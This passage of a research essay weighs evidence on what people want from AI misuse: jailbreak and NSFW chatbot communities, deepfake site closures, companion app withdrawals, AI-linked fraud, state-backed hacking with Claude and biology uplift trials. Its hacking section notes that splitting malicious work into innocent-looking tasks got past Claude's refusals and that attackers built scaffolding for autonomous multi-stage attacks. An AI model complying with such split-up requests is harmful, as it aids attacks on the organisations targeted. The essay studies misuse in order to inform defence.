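Among people who requested fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some people asked for nearly the same story repeatedly, sometimes for months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share involving fiction fell from 34% to 7%. A count of conversations therefore reflects how intensely a few people want something more than how many people want it.

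The site may also have attracted people who wanted material they would not request from an account in their own name. That could help explain why OpenAI found so little role-play on ChatGPT. Gupta and colleagues also doubt that the companies' figures are complete, because recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content. However, the companies may have included it in a broader category.

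A second collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023. OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 3.7% of the users' messages, and about 70% of the flagged messages contained sexual content. Messages flagged for harassment or hate were less common, at 1.1% of all messages. Few of these were attacks on the chatbot. More often, users wanted it to write something offensive, such as a racist joke.

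Judging by their first messages, many users seem to have arrived already wanting forbidden material. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 7% of first messages contained harassment or hate. For messages sent after the model had replied, the range was much narrower, from 0.3% to 2.3%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models differed mainly in which users they attracted, and that less restricted models drew more people who wanted forbidden material. However, the site assigned some models to users and let users choose others, and the data do not distinguish between these cases. If the conclusion is right, a strict chatbot's records will understate demand for forbidden material.

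These collections are better evidence about sex than about violence, because neither study reports how much violent fiction people requested. Both sites also attracted unusual users, and much of the fiction in the first collection needed no jailbreak.

### A few inventors and many users

Most people who use a jailbreak did not invent it. One of Inie and colleagues' participants thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were active in the early days, swapping ideas in group chats. By 2023, people had shared enough prompts online for Xinyue Shen and colleagues to assemble a large collection, which later researchers used to recognise jailbreaks. Zeng and colleagues found jailbreak wording in 6,403 messages on Chatbot Arena, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts. The wording was most common in opening messages, as one would expect if people were pasting copied prompts.

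Some people share jailbreaks because they want sexual role-play. Kieserman and colleagues found Character.AI users on Reddit asking one another how to get past the app's filters and congratulating those who succeeded.

On FlowGPT, people publish chatbots they have customised, which others can use without technical skill. *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines 376 chatbots tagged "NSFW", found by searching the site in May 2024. Each had had at least 1,000 conversations, and the average was about 70,000. Around three-quarters played characters, and 17% wrote stories. Only about one in twenty was a "do anything" chatbot, which claims to answer any request.

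The researchers also examined 307 conversations that users had made public. Two automated tools found sexual content in the users' messages in 47% and 39% of the conversations, and violence in 21% and 14%. The researchers read 90 of the conversations themselves and found sexual aggression in the users' messages in 34, content related to extremism, terrorism or organised crime in two, and scams in none. A few users asked "do anything" chatbots about making bombs. One reply advised obtaining a massive amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few people could do.

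In about a fifth of the conversations, the chatbot produced sexual content although the user's messages contained none, but anyone who opens a chatbot with a tag associated with sex presumably expects it. The study is also not evidence that people want sex from jailbroken chatbots more than other things, because the researchers searched for that tag. A chatbot for writing scam emails would probably not have it, and its users would be unlikely to publish their conversations.

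### Children and real people

Some of this demand is for harmful material. For *Character Flaws* (2025), Graphika, a company that maps online communities, searched five sites that host user-made characters. It found more than 10,000 characters that represented sexualised minors or took part in role-play about them. It found at most 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on each site, or 250 in total. Even among the characters based on mass shooters, most seemed to exist for erotic role-play.

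People could have used the same tools to build either kind of character, so the difference probably reflects what they wanted. But what a site allows evidently matters too, because nearly all of the sexualised minors were on one site. Graphika reports finding only "over 100" of them on the other four, so the two kinds of character may have been about equally common there.

Graphika also found that online groups encouraging eating disorders existed long before chatbots and adopted the new tools to make "coaches" that insult users for eating. This looks like latent demand. The groups that build erotic characters, however, formed around the technology itself. They hold weekly competitions, vote on ideas for new characters and accept requests from people who can't build their own, all of which could also induce demand.

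The harm depends on the request. An adult who has a chatbot write an explicit story about invented adults harms nobody in any obvious way. A chatbot that plays an abusive coach may badly harm a person with an eating disorder who asks for one. Graphika argues that role-play about abusing children can lead people to illegal material, but its count of characters does not test this. Other characters depicted real people, including a teenage version of a living actress. At least three represented George Floyd, whom a police officer murdered in 2020, and seemed designed for users to abuse. Such characters could distress his family, who never chose to use a chatbot.

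### The people who don't answer surveys

The main objection to treating most jailbreaking as play is that serious offenders have good reason to hide. They are unlikely to describe their plans in a survey or interview, or to publish their chats. Developers also try to block jailbreaks they learn about, so a fraudster with one that works has a reason to keep it secret. Public communities therefore show what most jailbreakers want but can leave out the few serious offenders.

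Even honest answers would not solve this problem, because the samples are too small. If all 231 people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried to get round a refusal were harmless, the share of dangerous people among everyone who tries could still be as high as about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. If 9% of the UK's roughly 55 million adults have tried, 1.3% of that group is about 65,000 people. The true number is presumably far smaller, but the survey is too small to show that.

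Fraudsters may not need a jailbreak, since many of their requests look innocent. The lack of fraud in jailbreaking communities is therefore weak evidence of how many people want to commit it.

The playful majority can also help the few dangerous users, who may be able to copy a method that someone else invented to get erotica. A developer might reduce the supply of jailbreaks by allowing more adult fiction, since fewer people would have a reason to invent them. Grosse and Ebert similarly suggest that looser limits or an experimental mode might suit some uses. But looser limits would not satisfy people who enjoy breaking the rules, who would probably move on to whatever the chatbot still refused.

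Developers have the data that could best show what people who jailbreak chatbots want. They could publish how many people, rather than how many messages, they refuse on each subject, and how many of those people keep trying for weeks. Someone who treats jailbreaking as a game will probably stop once it works, whereas someone who plans to use the answer is more likely to ask practical questions afterwards. Developers could also publish how many accounts they ban for each reason, which would show how common the cases in their misuse reports are.

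Bans and refusals reveal only what a developer's software detects, so someone would also need to check a random sample of the conversations it passes. One member of Zeng's team read 29 messages that neither of the team's detection methods had flagged and found that four should have been. Even a thorough check would leave out people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because no developer sees what they ask.

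## Does harm fall when a tool is withdrawn?

When a tool disappears, harm falls unless the people who lose it find an equally harmful substitute. Studies of crime and suicide suggest that many people never look for one. But after a large sexual deepfake site closed, posting rose on other sites. People who lost companion chatbots have grieved, protested and sometimes moved to other apps, but nobody has counted how many moved.

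Withdrawing a tool is the clearest test of the competing views because access changes suddenly, while people's wants probably stay much the same for the first few weeks. If demand is fixed and close substitutes exist, users should switch to them and the harm should continue. If harm depends mainly on access, it should fall. If the product created the demand, people should gradually stop wanting it after it is gone.

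### Counting who resumes elsewhere

Displacement is the move of users to another tool, place or method when they lose one. It reduces the benefit of a withdrawal:

net reduction = users cut off − (users who resume elsewhere × relative harm of the substitute)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool is withdrawn from 1,000 users who each did one unit of harm with it, and 600 of them resume elsewhere. If they do as much harm with the substitute, total harm falls from 1,000 units to 600. If the substitute has no safeguards and each of them does twice as much harm with it, total harm rises to 1,200 units, even though 400 people stopped.

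The sum leaves out people who would have started using the tool later, and counting them would increase the benefit of withdrawing it. It also leaves out the harm that losing the tool may do to people, which would reduce the benefit.

### Burglars, and gas ovens

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras to test a long-standing worry among criminologists, that stopping crime in one place merely moves it to another. They found signs of displacement in about a quarter of their observations. In about as many, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure did not target. When crime moved to nearby areas, it tended to rise less there than it fell in the original place.

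Displacement is harder to detect when offenders switch to a different kind of crime or move outside the area researchers study. Switching is presumably easier online, because someone who loses a website can find another with a search, whereas a burglar who gives up on one street has to learn a new one.

British suicides are a more striking case, because few wants seem stronger than the wish to die. Until the 1960s, British homes used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers then gradually switched to gas without it. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew report in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries. Suicides by domestic gas fell from about 2,300, more than 40% of the total, to almost none over the same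 period, while the total fell by about 2,000. If nothing else had changed, only about one in eight of the people who would have used gas killed themselves another way.

Nobody had made these people less unhappy. A suicidal crisis often passes, and someone who lacks an easy means at the worst moment may not look for another. This suggests that when a want is strong but brief, few people may switch to another means. The result may apply to an angry teenager who wants a humiliating picture of a classmate that evening, but less well to a hobbyist who has collected sexual deepfakes for years.

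### Reddit's bans

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned several communities for harassment and hate, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2017) found that more members of the banned communities than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%, and the other Reddit communities they joined did not become more hateful. They could still have insulted people elsewhere on the site, so the drop suggests that they had been responding partly to an audience that rewarded such posts, which fits the design view. The study could not show what members did after leaving Reddit.

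In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that moved to new websites: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resented women for rejecting them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but posts by r/The_Donald's members showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. There was less activity on the new sites, but it may have been more harmful, and counting posts cannot show which effect was larger.

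In February 2018, Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a community for making sexual deepfakes. Many of its members moved to a new site called MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The site opened within a week or so of the ban and became one of the largest of its kind over the next seven years.

### The closing of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act against publishing sexual deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which it does not name.

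They needed to estimate how much people would have posted if neither event had happened. For each deepfake category, they built a baseline by combining other pornographic categories on the same site so that the mixture closely tracked the deepfake category before the House vote. They then measured how far the deepfake category departed from this baseline over the next 23 weeks.

| Site and category | Average weekly difference from the baseline |
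|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 (no clear effect) |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 (no clear effect) |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 |

The 4chan board is the best guide to demand because people go there to make requests. The researchers read 1,000 of the posts that opened discussions and found that 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom the requesters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

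Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved the activity around without reducing demand. The increase is hard to attribute entirely to people leaving MrDeepFakes, because that site averaged only about 130 posts a week (48,734 over roughly seven years), while Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Some of the growth probably came from better tools or from publicity about the new law. Posting on Website A also began to rise above the baseline in mid-March, before either event, at about the time of a British deadline for websites to assess their illegal content. 4chan's baseline is less reliable because the site had been offline for 11 days in April.

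The study is still good evidence that closing a leading site did not reduce posting across the others. It is weaker evidence about the law's effect, because platforms did not yet have to remove reported images and the researchers found no sign that these sites were doing so. It also does not show how many MrDeepFakes viewers stopped watching deepfakes after the site closed, or whether fewer beginners learned to make them once its forum was gone.

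Something similar happened in the United States in 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found the number of advertisements and the number of visitors to foreign sites had risen significantly within months.

### Civitai's ban

Civitai, a model-sharing site, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025 and then banned all depictions of real people. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models built for harmful purposes, found that many such models moved to CivArchive, a less strictly moderated site, right after the April change. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a report that about 5,000 deepfake models moved to Hugging Face after the full ban. That is about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, although the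 two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of model.

We can't infer that six-sevenths of the harm stopped, because anyone who had downloaded a model could keep using it at home, and one copy on another site can serve everyone who used the original. The 5,000 may also have been the most popular models. But an archived copy harms nobody until someone uses it. *Monet* found that models on CivArchive had more downloads on average than those on the other sites it studied, so people evidently wanted at least some of them.

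Withdrawing a downloadable model therefore affects newcomers more than existing users. If fewer people start making sexual deepfakes because the models are harder to find, the benefit will appear slowly, and counting the models that moved will not measure it.

### Replika and Character.AI

Companion chatbots run on a company's own computers, so the company can withdraw a chatbot or one of its features from everyone at once. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content. Chatbots that had flirted the day before now asked to change the subject. On 24 March, the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

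This was a poor test of displacement, because existing users only had to wait seven weeks. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 Reddit posts from just before and after the removal. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, which shows that many people valued what they had lost, but the researchers did not track where users went. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, found that several people fed up with restrictions left one app but kept using intimate chatbots elsewhere.

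Character.AI tried a narrower withdrawal. On 25 November 2025, facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says they could still make videos and stories with the characters. Some probably kept having the conversations too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, young people still got in.

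In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots that were probably written by teenagers. One user had relied on the app to cope with mental health problems and lost access because they were a minor. Another quit because the platform wanted to check their age by examining their face. Some posters accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. The posts describe what the limits meant to particular teenagers, but they do not show how many stopped using companion chatbots or whether those who did were better off.

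Character.AI's later bankruptcy doesn't show whether harm falls when a tool is withdrawn either. The company filed on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but its chatbots stayed online throughout. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, so the bankruptcy does not show that demand collapsed when teenagers lost access.

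On 2 December, Character.ai announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million. Adults would keep their characters and chat histories, but the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through, teenagers will also lose the access that earlier limits had left them.

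### China's companion rules

The largest withdrawal took place in China. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and from encouraging emotional dependence in users of any age. The rules do not ban companions for adults, but ByteDance and Alibaba still ended the companion features of their Doubao and Qwen chatbots that day, and Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. Qwen's companions disappeared immediately, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to transfer theirs to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app for such characters. Smaller services made changes and stayed open.

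Many users were upset to lose their AI companions. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that a 24-year-old cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend. The two had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen who had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a copy of her former boyfriend. She transferred it to Maoxiang and also paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same.

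Several chatbot services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), which gives no figures. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Some users kept their original companions, some moved them, and some rebuilt them from saved conversations. Others invested less in such relationships or gave them up. Running a companion on their own computer required equipment and skills that many lacked.

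None of this evidence measures displacement. Journalists look for people with a story to tell, and someone who deleted the app without minding much is unlikely to give an interview or post about it. Yuan and colleagues say they were not estimating how common each response was. The number of people cut off is also unknown. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, but most of them may never have used a companion.

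It is also unclear whether the harm fell. Chen told reporters that her chatting had become an addiction and had made her cling to the past. If she uses the replacement less because it is less convincing, the withdrawal may have helped her, although she would gladly pay to undo it. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also support the people who turned to chatbots for comfort. That seems right if these people were lonely before they used chatbots, since losing the app does not by itself give them anyone to talk to.

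### When the withdrawal does the harm

Before Character.AI cut off teenagers, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing a companion too quickly could put some of them at risk of self-harm or suicide (KQED, *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*). The evidence from Reddit gives this concern some support.

After Replika removed erotic role-play, posts in its communities that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. People were also posting far more, so their share of all posts rose less, from 0.13% to 0.65%. De Freitas and colleagues then read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems. Only 34 did, but 32 of those attributed the problems to the change in Replika.

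*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Signs of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts rose immediately after these events, allowing for trends in other communities. The rise was generally larger when a company removed more of what sustained users' relationships with the AI. For some kinds of distress, it was also larger when the company gave users less help with the transition.

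These studies probably overstate how much a typical withdrawal hurts a typical user. Unhappy people have more reason to post after a change, so a community can look more distressed without most of its members feeling worse. Do and colleagues also left out changes short of a full loss of access unless there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The effects they measured were immediate or short-term, while any benefit from using a companion less might take months to appear. In the French trial described earlier, four weeks of daily personal conversations with AI left people lonelier, so stopping might eventually help some users who are upset at first.

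Companies can ease users' grief when they close a companion app, but some ways of doing so make displacement more likely. Letting people export their conversations or transfer a character to another app may help because they can continue the relationship. This is sensible if the companion was mostly harmless and the company closed it for other reasons, but it partly defeats the purpose if the aim was to reduce dependence. Advance notice and help in finding other support would avoid this problem.

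### Close substitutes

The deepfake cases fit the demand view best. Someone who wants a fake sexual image can usually get a similar one from another site or model, so closing one did little to stop posting. Reddit's bans fit the access view better, because the communities shrank when they had to move. Their members partly wanted a large audience, which they could not get on a new website.

Strong demand does not always lead to displacement. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users were distraught, but relatively few talked about moving to another service, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). They felt that their companion was that particular model, so nothing could replace it. Other people think of a companion as something they can carry between services. One user in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) said of theirs, "We started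 on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Two equally attached users might therefore respond to a withdrawal in opposite ways, so a company could not conclude that its users didn't care just because few of them moved to a rival.

### What would settle it

To calculate the net reduction, researchers would need to track the same people's use of every service before and after a withdrawal. Volunteers' phones could record this, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment on social media. Repeated surveys could show whether people who stopped became less lonely and people who moved to another service became lonelier. A year of data would be much more useful than a month, because grief may fade and a habit may return.

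Researchers would also need a comparison group, and Character.AI's age limit offers one, since people just under 18 lost their conversations while people just over 18 kept them. If the younger group then used other companion apps much more than the older group, that would be evidence of displacement, and a difference in their wellbeing would show whether the limit had helped. Teenagers who lied about their age would weaken the comparison. In China, comparing Doubao's users with Qwen's could suggest how much an official transfer route encourages people to continue, if the two groups were otherwise similar.

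For deepfakes, the most important missing figure is the number of people depicted. A count of posts is the same whether a thousand images show one actress or a thousand different schoolgirls. If US platforms published how many different people asked them each month to remove such images under the Take It Down Act, researchers could check whether fewer people became victims after a site closed. That count would still miss anyone who never found out about the images.

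## Fraud, hacking and weapons

People wanted to steal, spy and kill long before they had AI, so a sudden rise in these harms is more likely to come from new capability than from new desires. Recent hacking fits this explanation fairly well. Fraud is harder to judge, because losses were rising before chatbots were widespread and nobody knows how much AI has added. Few people have had either the desire or the skill to make biological weapons, and AI could spread the skill much faster than the desire.

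### Fraud losses and the AI label

Victims of internet crime reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

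| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

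In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The AI shares could be too high or too low, because they depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Few people can tell whether software wrote an email, but someone who put money into a bogus "AI trading" fund might mention AI even if the criminals never used any. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and total investment losses shows that many victims do not realise AI may be involved, though the same gap would appear if most of these criminals did not use AI.

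beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate of AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, from the Consumer Federation of America. That is about 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation therefore seems to have allowed for crimes that victims did not report, but not for AI that they did not notice.

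Trends over several years are more informative but still inconclusive. American losses to investment fraud rose by 89% between 2023 and 2025, but they had already more than doubled in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Almost all of the later growth came from extra complaints, since the average loss per complaint rose by only about 3%. Losses to business email compromise also rose by only about 3% over those two years, even though a chatbot can easily write a convincing message from a chief executive, perhaps because writing the message was never the main obstacle to that crime.

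Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or other details, is more puzzling. Complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while reported losses grew more than elevenfold, from $19 million to $216 million. Better-written messages could explain both changes, since more people would be fooled and fewer would notice the scam. The figures could also reflect a few very large thefts or a change in how people classify what happened to them.

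British banks do not publish the share of fraud losses that involves AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, puts total losses at £1.28 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024 but slightly less than the £1.31 billion lost in 2021. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% and romance scams by 23%, both to record highs, although some of these scams began years before the victims noticed. Losses fell for scams in which criminals pose as a chief executive, a bank or the police, even though cloned voices might seem especially useful for these scams.

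UK Finance credits the fall partly to banks' investment in prevention. For example, a bank can warn a customer when the name on an account does not match the person they think they are paying. This check does little for someone who trusts a fake investment firm and means to pay it. Criminals may all have better tools, but these increase losses only where defences have not kept up.

### The costs AI lowers

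AI mainly saves fraudsters labour. A romance or investment scam can take weeks of conversation, and criminal networks run compounds where trafficking victims do this work. The FBI says AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target. AI also makes fake profiles, celebrity endorsements and imitations of a relative's voice easier to produce. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to calls from supposed relatives in distress, a tiny part of the total despite the attention such calls receive.

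Cheaper labour can increase fraud even if nobody becomes greedier. A fraudster who cares only about money will approach a target if this sum is positive:

expected profit = chance of success × amount stolen − cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one target in 1,000 pays a fraudster $2,000, so each attempt brings in $2 on average. If a worker's time costs $5 per attempt, the fraudster loses money and leaves these people alone. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, each attempt makes an average profit of $1.50, so the fraudster starts targeting them, even though the fraudster's desire for money hasn't changed.

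AI helps fraudsters less with collecting the money. They still need bank accounts or cryptocurrency to receive it, which gives the authorities a chance to intervene. In 2025 an FBI team froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took up. British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorisation. So even if AI gave a criminal unlimited free conversation with victims, the difficulty of moving the money could still limit how much they stole.

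### What hackers made of AI in 2025

Criminals who want money do not automatically want AI, because they already have tools that work. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, examined how criminals weighed up AI by reading 163 conversations held on 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. The conversations contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people, on forums ranging from beginners' boards to invitation-only communities.

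Contributors most often discussed how to use ordinary commercial models for crime, including how to get round their safeguards. They also discussed 27 AI products made for criminals, but only six came up in more than two conversations. Experienced members dismissed several as scams, or as ordinary chatbots that had been jailbroken and renamed.

About 18% of the conversations focused on concerns. Some contributors found AI-written code unreliable, and others complained that AI-written posts were lowering the quality of the forums. Experienced users warned that AI companies monitored conversations and worked with the police. One programmer who had played down AI's abilities added that he was probably trying to protect his job.

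Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", and that AI looked more promising for fraud than for writing malicious software. The forum users they studied had plenty of criminal intent, and many had access to good commercial models, so doubts about capability probably did a lot to hold them back. Fear of being caught also mattered. The sample is biased, since undercover analysts write some forum posts and criminals with a valuable method tend to keep it to themselves.

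Developers drew similar conclusions from their own records. In January 2025, Google reported that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini model to work faster but not yet to do anything new. OpenAI said much the same in October about the groups it had banned. In November, however, Google described malicious programs that queried a language model while running, some of which were still experimental.

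### From advice to attack

Also in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the remaining work. Claude sometimes invented results, which slowed the attackers down.

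*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared the group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned, and found that dozens of less dangerous users had tried about as many techniques. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for instructions. Testing a model's answers to single questions would not have revealed this danger.

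Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 according to the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and only 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

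The rise may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and the score measures how worrying a case is, not how much harm it did. Still, more of the users Anthropic caught asked for help inside networks they had apparently already entered, which suggests a real change in what they could do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. Criminals suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data from about 200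 of its customers. Anthropic says that a year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and it says they are not typical. It also has no comparison group, so its judgment about what the attackers could have done without AI is an informed guess. The attackers had ordinary motives. The activist had political enemies, the extortionists wanted money, and a Russian espionage group wanted secrets about Ukraine's drones. These motives explain whom they attacked, but new capability better explains how so few people attacked so many targets.

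None of the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. The attackers used less powerful versions of Claude, often with software that let several AI agents work together. Anthropic's safeguards may have kept criminals from misusing the stronger models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some who did. Either way, these cases don't yet show what crime would look like if such models were freely available.

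Safeguards did not always work on the less powerful models. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but was less consistent once he split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor described this difficulty with phishing emails, and it applies to software too.

By 2026, criminals clearly wanted access to AI. Anthropic found groups whose only aim was to steal other people's access to AI systems, which they used for attacks or sold through brokers. One group ran its attacks on its victims' own accounts, so the victims paid for them. Forum users had expressed doubts about AI in early 2025, so these thefts suggest that criminal demand for AI grew as the tools improved, although the two studies looked at different people.

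### Weapons that people already know how to build

Most users who sought help with conventional weapons already had the equipment and expertise. Anthropic describes six such cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved software for weapons, including a guided rocket and a drone swarm, and two involved buying parts or gathering intelligence. The group in Yemen was running three weapons programmes.

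Armed groups and military suppliers have always wanted better weapons, so demand is not scarce here. AI apparently saved them engineering time. It would do much less for someone who wanted the same weapons but didn't already have a rocket.

### The record of biological attacks

Biological attacks by people outside governments are very rare. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) searched a global database of terrorist attacks and found 33 that involved biological agents between 1970 and 2019. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806.

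Most of the injuries came from one attack in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon restaurants, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died and they lost the election.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried much harder to kill people. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and several years in which the police left it largely alone. Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and describe the cult's repeated failures with biological weapons. The anthrax bacteria it released in Tokyo in 1993 were a harmless strain. It had more success with chemicals, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

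In 2001, someone in the United States posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before he could be tried, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the person behind the deadliest of these biological attacks was one of the few who already had the skill.

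The record therefore suggests that few people have tried, and that even a determined group could fail for lack of skill. It doesn't measure how many people wanted to try, because some may have given up when it looked hopeless, and others may have failed so early that nobody found out.

### Trials with novices

If a lack of skill has been the main obstacle, the important question is whether AI supplies that skill. Trials of how much AI improves people's performance have had different results for written work and laboratory work.

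In an early written trial, AI gave people little help with planning biological threats, but in a later one it helped much more. OpenAI tested 50 biologists and 50 students in 2024. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about the steps in creating a biological threat, but the difference could have been due to chance. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

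*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect on a range of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices may have contributed little.

The results were different for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. They attempted safe tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

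The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Vaccaro and colleagues want such studies to be able to detect a fivefold uplift. That would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group, so the trial would very probably have detected it.

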